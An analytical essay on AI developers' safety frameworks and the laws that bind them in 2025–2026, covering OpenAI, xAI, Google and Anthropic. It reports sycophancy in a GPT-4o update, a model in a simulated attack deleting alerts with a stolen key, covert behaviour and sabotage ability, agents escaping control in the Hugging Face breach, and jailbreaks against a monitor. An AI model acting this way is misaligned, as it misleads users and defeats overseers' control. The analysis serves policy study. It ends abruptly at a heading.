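OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers through its API (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025). The next day, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the company had planned to offer the model only to developers but added it because users asked for it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then gave a fuller defence, which *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, the company's leading reasoning model, in intelligence. He described its safety considerations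 as "substantial" but different from those of a frontier model.

Heidecke's argument has some merit. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April and reported in its system card that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found the model below the High threshold in all three tracked categories. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in every area, it was probably below those thresholds too, and a second full report would have added little about catastrophic risk. The Seoul definition also fits the argument, since it covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

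This inference is less reliable than a test, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limits. Without a report, they write, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits. The public also could not compare GPT-4.1 with o3 on the day GPT-4.1 launched, because o3 and its system card came out two days later.

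OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses "frontier" to define which releases it covers. A company that decides a model is not frontier can therefore skip the process without violating the framework. That decision may be reasonable, but the company makes it early and alone, and it gets little attention.

OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models, on the same day it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists the kinds of results on the page, such as how often a model makes things up, how likely it is to produce harmful content, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. OpenAI can update the page after a model's launch, so it can show changes that a system card would miss.

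### Grok 4

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too, including the one to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts this with Elon Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. xAI seems to have offered little explanation. KnowTechie reports that the company said it had run "dangerous capability evaluations", but it did not release the results.

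Researchers at competing companies took the unusual step of objecting publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that other developers, including DeepSeek in China, customarily publish such documents. OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier, but it had argued that GPT-4.1 was not among the most capable models. xAI would have had difficulty making that excuse for its newest flagship.

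Barak also criticised Grok's "companion mode", which Futurism quotes him as saying takes existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots and "tries to amplify them". No capability threshold would have addressed this complaint. Grok had also produced racist and pro-Nazi material that month, which a statement from its account attributed to faulty prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Willison (2025) relays the doubts of a developer who argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models so far. If the developer is right, xAI had done less than other companies to build good behaviour into the model itself. In either case, a company can alter a product by changing its prompt after it has finished testing the model, so a card published at launch might not have described what users later saw.

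### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the mistake, says that this went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and acknowledges that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

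The problem arose in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

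Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one, people seemed to like the update.
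- Experienced staff who spent time talking to the model were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its launch review. It therefore had only good metrics and a few testers' unease to go on. OpenAI launched on the basis of the metrics, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

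The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was that it pleased them too readily. A model with a worse version of this fault might have scored even better. This is a problem for the view that launch teams are best placed to find a product's dangers. OpenAI's team had access to the product and had test results from real users, but those results favoured the behaviour that the team should have caught.

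OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would formally treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch review and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

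The new rule has the advantage of being set before the launches it governs, but it is vague. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before it withholds a model. The people running a later launch could hear the same complaint that something feels off and again decide that it is not serious enough to stop the release. OpenAI's account of what went wrong is persuasive, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself, but it includes no test scores and does not say how many testers were uneasy.

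### Grok's images of real people

Grok's image tools harmed people who had never used the product. Around January 2026, users of X, the social network under the same ownership as xAI, asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but payment was a poor condition for access because subscribers could still make the same images as before. It then said it would restrict the images themselves by blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

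Altering a photograph is an ordinary ability, and testing how well a model does it would not have revealed the danger, because the harm depended on whose photograph it was, whether that person had consented, and how easily the result could spread. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on the setting as well as the model. In this case, though, the same company ran both the image generator and the network where people shared the results, so it was well placed to add the safeguard before launch.

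### Harm below the catastrophic threshold

A company can obey a framework limited to catastrophic risk and still release a harmful product. OpenAI published a new version of its framework on 15 April 2025, and the next day it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models to go through the new process. The GPT-4o update followed nine days later. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update made the model better at building weapons, hacking or automating AI research. If it did not, OpenAI had no reason under the framework to hold it back.

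OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that month, but keeping the category might not have helped with the sycophancy problem. Kahn and Nolan describe the category as covering a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful acts or false beliefs. A sycophantic model mostly reinforces what its user already thinks, so a test of how well it changes minds could easily miss the problem.

Another change was more relevant to the GPT-4o update. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the revised framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that, like the updated GPT-4o, have had further training. But even a full review would have looked for the three tracked dangers.

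The narrow scope was deliberate. Governments at Seoul had welcomed frameworks "focused on severe risks", and there is a good argument for that focus. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot in a few days, but it cannot reverse an epidemic. If every fault in tone or taste counted as a framework violation, the people responsible for managing catastrophic risk would spend much of their time on lesser problems, and their colleagues might start treating violations as routine.

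The argument works less well for the Grok images. Blocking new edits does not remove copies people have already saved and shared, so the harm to the person pictured may be impossible to undo. That harm is grave for the person but falls far below OpenAI's standard for severe harm. Many small harms can also add up to a large one when hundreds of millions of people use a product, and a threshold based on a single catastrophe leaves them out.

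A statement that a model is below every capability threshold covers only the risks those thresholds measure. Protection against other harms depends on the launch review, product safeguards, and laws that apply to the product regardless of what the company's policy covers. The Seoul signatories had promised to prioritize research on the societal risks of their models, but the thresholds at which they might have to stop applied only to severe risks.

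### Later practice

Google now keeps a public list of its model cards. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* show when each card was last updated, not necessarily when it was first published, but they suggest much shorter gaps between release and model card than in 2025. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the last of the four came out on 2 September 2026. Counting back 106 days puts the first at about 19 May, the date on the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Doshi, who had defended the "experimental" release in 2025, said in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026) that Google's evaluations now go beyond "traditional harms".

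OpenAI's reports now cover more everyday behaviour. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for an everyday chat model, includes mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers over a conversation. OpenAI also announces small changes that it might once have made quietly, such as the January 2026 adjustment to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality listed in its *Model Release Notes*. In February 2026, the company removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT.

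xAI and its competitors now have less freedom to decide whether to report at all, because California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

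## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws that bind companies to their published policies

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February, along with a system card. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had done what its Preparedness Framework required for a model this capable, and whether a company that falls short of its own policy now also breaks the law.

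### What OpenAI released

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests, each matched to a skill that attackers had needed in every severe incident the company analysed: finding and exploiting flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one set, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Its clearest gain was in simulated attacks on a practice network, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, although it could have argued otherwise, since it considered good scores necessary but not sufficient for a High finding.

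OpenAI's safeguards sort security requests into three groups. Dual-use requests, which can help both defenders and attackers, are either low-risk or high-risk, and plainly harmful ones, such as requests to steal passwords, form the third group. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, to answer high-risk ones as usefully as possible without the dangerous detail, and to refuse harmful ones. To check the result, a fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides which group the material belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI can also send risky traffic to a less capable model, and it records strikes that can lead to a ban.

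Fortune (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users got the model first, while OpenAI held back full access through its API. The company also opened a programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, which covers work such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and taking malware apart. Any logged-in user had the advanced abilities by default, and only those who often used these abilities had to verify their identity to keep them. Members of the programme who repeatedly sought harmful help could still lose access.

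OpenAI's own tests had found weaknesses in the monitor. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous answers, and about three in four of the answers it flagged were false alarms. In 1,375 hours of attacks, testers found six universal jailbreaks, each getting forbidden answers to all six sample requests. Another 2,151 hours produced 132 confirmed cases of the monitor failing to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that succeeded on 78% of its test set, with up to 200 tries per request.

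OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its testers had found and promised to fix them. It reasoned that jailbreaks took real effort to find, that account monitoring would still apply to anyone who used one, and that it could patch them quickly. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. A more cautious group could have decided to wait based on the same figures, and the framework would not have ruled out either decision.

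### The disputed clause

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected instead that a High finding in cybersecurity also required safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself is the threat (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. The company told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

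Four passages of the framework bear on the question, along with a note that OpenAI added to the system card.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: safeguards required at High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's. Large-scale internal use is the only condition |
| Framework: the risk at High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | OpenAI's. The danger arises only if the model is also autonomous |
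| Framework: entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report "If a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | Unclear. Taken literally, every High model needs the report, but the sentence appears under a heading about autonomous models |
| Framework: appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one of five claims that can show the safeguards are good enough | The Midas Project's. OpenAI has to make the argument and support it |
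| System card: note on internal deployment | Safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's. The note takes the phrase from the description of the risk and applies it to the requirement |

The text supports The Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of the clause's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to escape its controls. But the framework's appendix already covers such a model. OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy, using tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. Under OpenAI's reading in the system card, a model without autonomy never triggers the requirement, so nobody has to write that argument down for review.

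The difference mattered because OpenAI's evidence was limited. The company admitted in the card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the use had taken place, so the monitoring could not prevent harm, which a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would need it to do. The monitoring records suggested that the model was rarely misaligned.

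OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out. But it had no good way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on the absence of evidence that the model had it.

The test results in the card are mixed. In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular, and it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite being told not to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour and a stronger ability to sabotage AI research than in any model it had evaluated before. Apollo warned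 that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI's case for going without the misalignment safeguards was largely an argument of that type.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have admitted it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. Encode is an interested party, since a California State Assembly analysis lists it among the sponsors of SB 53, but the complaint about timing is still fair. OpenAI did not change the framework's text, but it announced a narrower meaning on the day the clause would have applied, which has much the same effect as editing it. The company said that future versions would make the meaning explicit.

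Even as the critics interpret it, the clause covered only internal deployment. OpenAI could have obeyed it fully and still launched the same product on the same day, unless its engineers had needed to use the model internally to finish the product.

The argument returned after the Hugging Face breach in July, which involved two OpenAI models. The models reportedly worked unaided for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were this time. OpenAI would have found it very hard to repeat its February defence that the model was not autonomous.

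### How SB 53 works

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, again defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It can change the framework, but it must publish any significant change within 30 days and give its reasons.

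Whenever the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in that assessment. This requirement closes much of the gap that let companies launch models without a system card in 2025. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

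Only the attorney general, not watchdogs or injured users, can enforce these duties, by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so its force depends on what the company chose to promise. Johnston, whose group accused OpenAI of violating the law, said it requires a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it or change it openly, and not lie about it. He thought such a low standard made a violation especially embarrassing.

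SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Codex dispute was therefore about a subject the law covers, even though the clause in question did not affect customers.

### What the attorney general did

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. The legal question remains open, because an office may decline a case for many reasons, including a shortage of staff or a belief that the company's reading was reasonable.

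The Hugging Face attack got a stronger response. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

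The state brought the case under much older laws. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it had strong safeguards while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that during experiments and training, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

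OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to the safeguards it had strengthened.

The choice of law affects which published policies can count against a company. A claim of breach under SB 53 depends on which document is the company's official framework. Unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices, so a promise in a blog post or a voluntary policy could also count. Its penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), but the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state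 also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices, monitor its models and secure its test environments. Such an order could affect how OpenAI develops models well before any launch.

By then, OpenAI had itself asked for tougher rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company called for California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, such as conduct that bypasses another company's security. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The request implies that OpenAI did not think the existing law clearly required such monitoring.

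### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary text with detailed commitments. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and it proceeds with development, release or use only if they are. It also gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model enters the EU market. The company may publish only summaries, so the regulator can see more than the public does.

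The report has to stay current. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to revising a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier risk assessment no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether an update is due. It makes exceptions if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

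The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power, so the European law comes closest of these laws to letting an outsider decide what remains on sale. It is less clear whether the Commission would use that power against a company whose own framework rated the risk acceptable, because it would then have to show that the company's judgement was wrong, not just its paperwork.

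New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to that of SB 53.

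### Separate documents for the law

When a law penalizes companies for violating their published frameworks, they have a reason to choose carefully which document to make official. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework as its official document, covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. So when Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to delay models, it was not changing its designated framework under SB 53.

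In May 2026, less than four months after the Codex dispute began, OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under SB 53. It defines cyber ability the same way the Preparedness Framework does but attaches different consequences to those definitions.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model | Covers internal deployment "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |
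| Most dangerous level of cyber ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| A model acting against its developers | Safeguards linked to the tracked categories | A separate category for loss of control, with levels that OpenAI mostly calls exploratory |
| Safeguards at each level | A list of required types for each category | "Appropriate" measures, without a list for each level |
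| Changes to the document | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and leadership decides | The legal department oversees them, and OpenAI publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days |

The legal document has no counterpart to the clause that caused the dispute in February. Anyone accusing OpenAI of the same failure today would have to show that its measures against loss of control were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that a required safeguard was missing. The document also omits the halt on development at the most dangerous level. OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for further development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not say what happens to development if the risk is too high. This omission became important when OpenAI later classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

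The legal document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some places. It treats loss of control as a danger in its own right, while the framework treats it mainly as a complication of other abilities. The document also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement, and sets out a process for handling incidents and reporting them to the authorities.

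Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy. SB 53 requires the compliance framework to address internal use too, including the circumvention of oversight. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer includes the promise to delay models, so its two documents differ less than OpenAI's do.

### Does the law strengthen policies or dilute them?

Some evidence suggests that the law makes these documents matter more. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked criticism, and xAI showed with Grok 4 that a company could tolerate a lot of criticism. In February, OpenAI had to defend its reading of one clause against a charge that carried fines. Its lawyers now oversee changes to the legal framework, and lawyers who know that the attorney general may read it will want engineers to confirm that what it says is true. Companies also have to publish a report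 at launch, whatever they call the release.

Yet the Codex dispute shows why a company might promise less. The Midas Project's allegation is based on the most specific sentence about safeguards for internal use in OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI had promised only appropriate safeguards, the Midas Project would have had little to allege. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a loose one and keeping it. OpenAI's legal document omits the strict clause, as this incentive would predict.

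The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI wrote the new document to escape the old clause. Anthropic had separated its documents before anyone accused a company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI also needed another text anyway, because the European code requires material that the Preparedness Framework lacks, such as the treatment of harmful manipulation. And OpenAI kept the clause in its voluntary policy, though a company mainly worried about embarrassment might have removed it. A draft of the Frontier Governance Framework, or an email about what to leave out of it, would be much better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the dates.

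A separate compliance document may also protect a company less than it appears to. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers the management of catastrophic risk in general, so a false claim to be following the Preparedness Framework might still break the law. California's suit relies on the gap between what OpenAI told the public and what it allegedly did, regardless of which document the company designated for regulators. If the state wins on that point, promises outside the compliance framework will also carry legal risk, and companies could respond either by keeping those promises or by making fewer of them.

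For now, the argument that the law dilutes companies' published policies is somewhat stronger than the argument for the law, except on what companies have to disclose. Neither SB 53 nor the European code is known to have changed when GPT-5.3-Codex was released, what features it had or who could use it. OpenAI held back API access and set up its programme for security professionals under the voluntary framework, which already required safeguards against misuse at the High level. If the attorney general enforced a vague promise, for instance by arguing that "appropriate" safeguards must at least match what the company's own experts had recommended, companies would gain much less from vague wording.

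## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld without the policy requiring it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, the company's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The new policy had no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic said it had not required the decision.

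### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the promise that later changed. The company committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It set thresholds in two fields: the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each threshold required a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 protections, for example, had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop thieves without government backing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

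If a model needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready, Anthropic could use other measures to keep the risk acceptable in the meantime instead of stopping. But it had barely defined the next level, ASL-4, and it promised to describe the protections for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. A model that reached a threshold before Anthropic had described those protections would therefore have had to wait.

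Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, contains no general promise of this kind. For each of four thresholds, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. The two lists differ a lot for a model that could help a team of experts create a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could neither get help from the model nor steal it, which would probably require security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

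One of the two publications Anthropic now promises is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant further risk. In it, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. In some cases, outsiders must also review the report.

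The second publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. One is for Anthropic to become better at finding jailbreaks itself than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. The goals are public but are not firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them. One was only to launch some security research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

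Neither publication can stop a launch. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the danger was high and still release the model, as long as it explained why.

### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

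When it announced the new text, Anthropic (2026) also pointed to slow progress by governments and to the difficulty of the protections that the old policy would eventually have required. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it decided that keeping its promise only on paper would defeat the purpose of the policy.

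Critics such as Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was abandoning commitments that others had relied on. Part of that dispute is about how firm the promise was. GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace the exceptions back to 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened this to any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. This wider exception had been in place for sixteen months when Anthropic dropped the promise. But it was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

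The two researchers disliked the rewrite at first because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks were unacceptable. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a worrying Risk Report would not get the same reaction. They came to accept the new version partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep.

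That preference is reasonable, but a promise puts pressure on a company to keep it, even if the company might still break it. Anthropic says it withdrew this one before its models reached the levels at which keeping it would have become very hard. People who trusted the company because of the promise have good reason to complain, even if the new policy is more realistic.

### Clauses about competitors

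OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows for careless competitors, in that OpenAI may relax its full requirements in response to them. Fortune reports that the clause drew criticism at the time. Anthropic's new clauses instead start from its lighter company plan and sometimes require it to do more.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | A competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; or it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk |
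| What the company does | It may relax its own requirements | If it is alone in the lead, it delays development and release until it has a strong safety argument. If its competitors are careful, it delays until it matches them |
| Limits | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor | The duty to delay as leader ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
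| If the evidence is unclear | The full requirements stay in force | The lighter company plan stays in force |

Anthropic added a commitment to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor adopts a clearly better protection at a cost Anthropic could match. It will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

OpenAI's clause is stricter as written. It depends on a competitor's release, which anyone can observe, and it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's clauses depend on what other companies are about to build and how well they protect it, which those companies mostly keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. Since Anthropic can proceed when it is unsure, the clauses are unlikely to delay a model often.

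### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

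Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start by offering the model to a small number of partners instead of making it generally available.

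Anthropic still published a full system card, its first for a model that it was not selling generally. In a footnote, the company states that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Consistent with this, the card concludes that catastrophic risk, as the policy defines it, remained low. Anthropic thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model.

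The policy did affect the safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview might be able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it ran real-time misuse classifiers on the model and controlled who could get an exemption. The partners were well-known organizations contracted to work on cybersecurity, so a launch team that considered only them might not have screened for biological misuse.

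### Who got access

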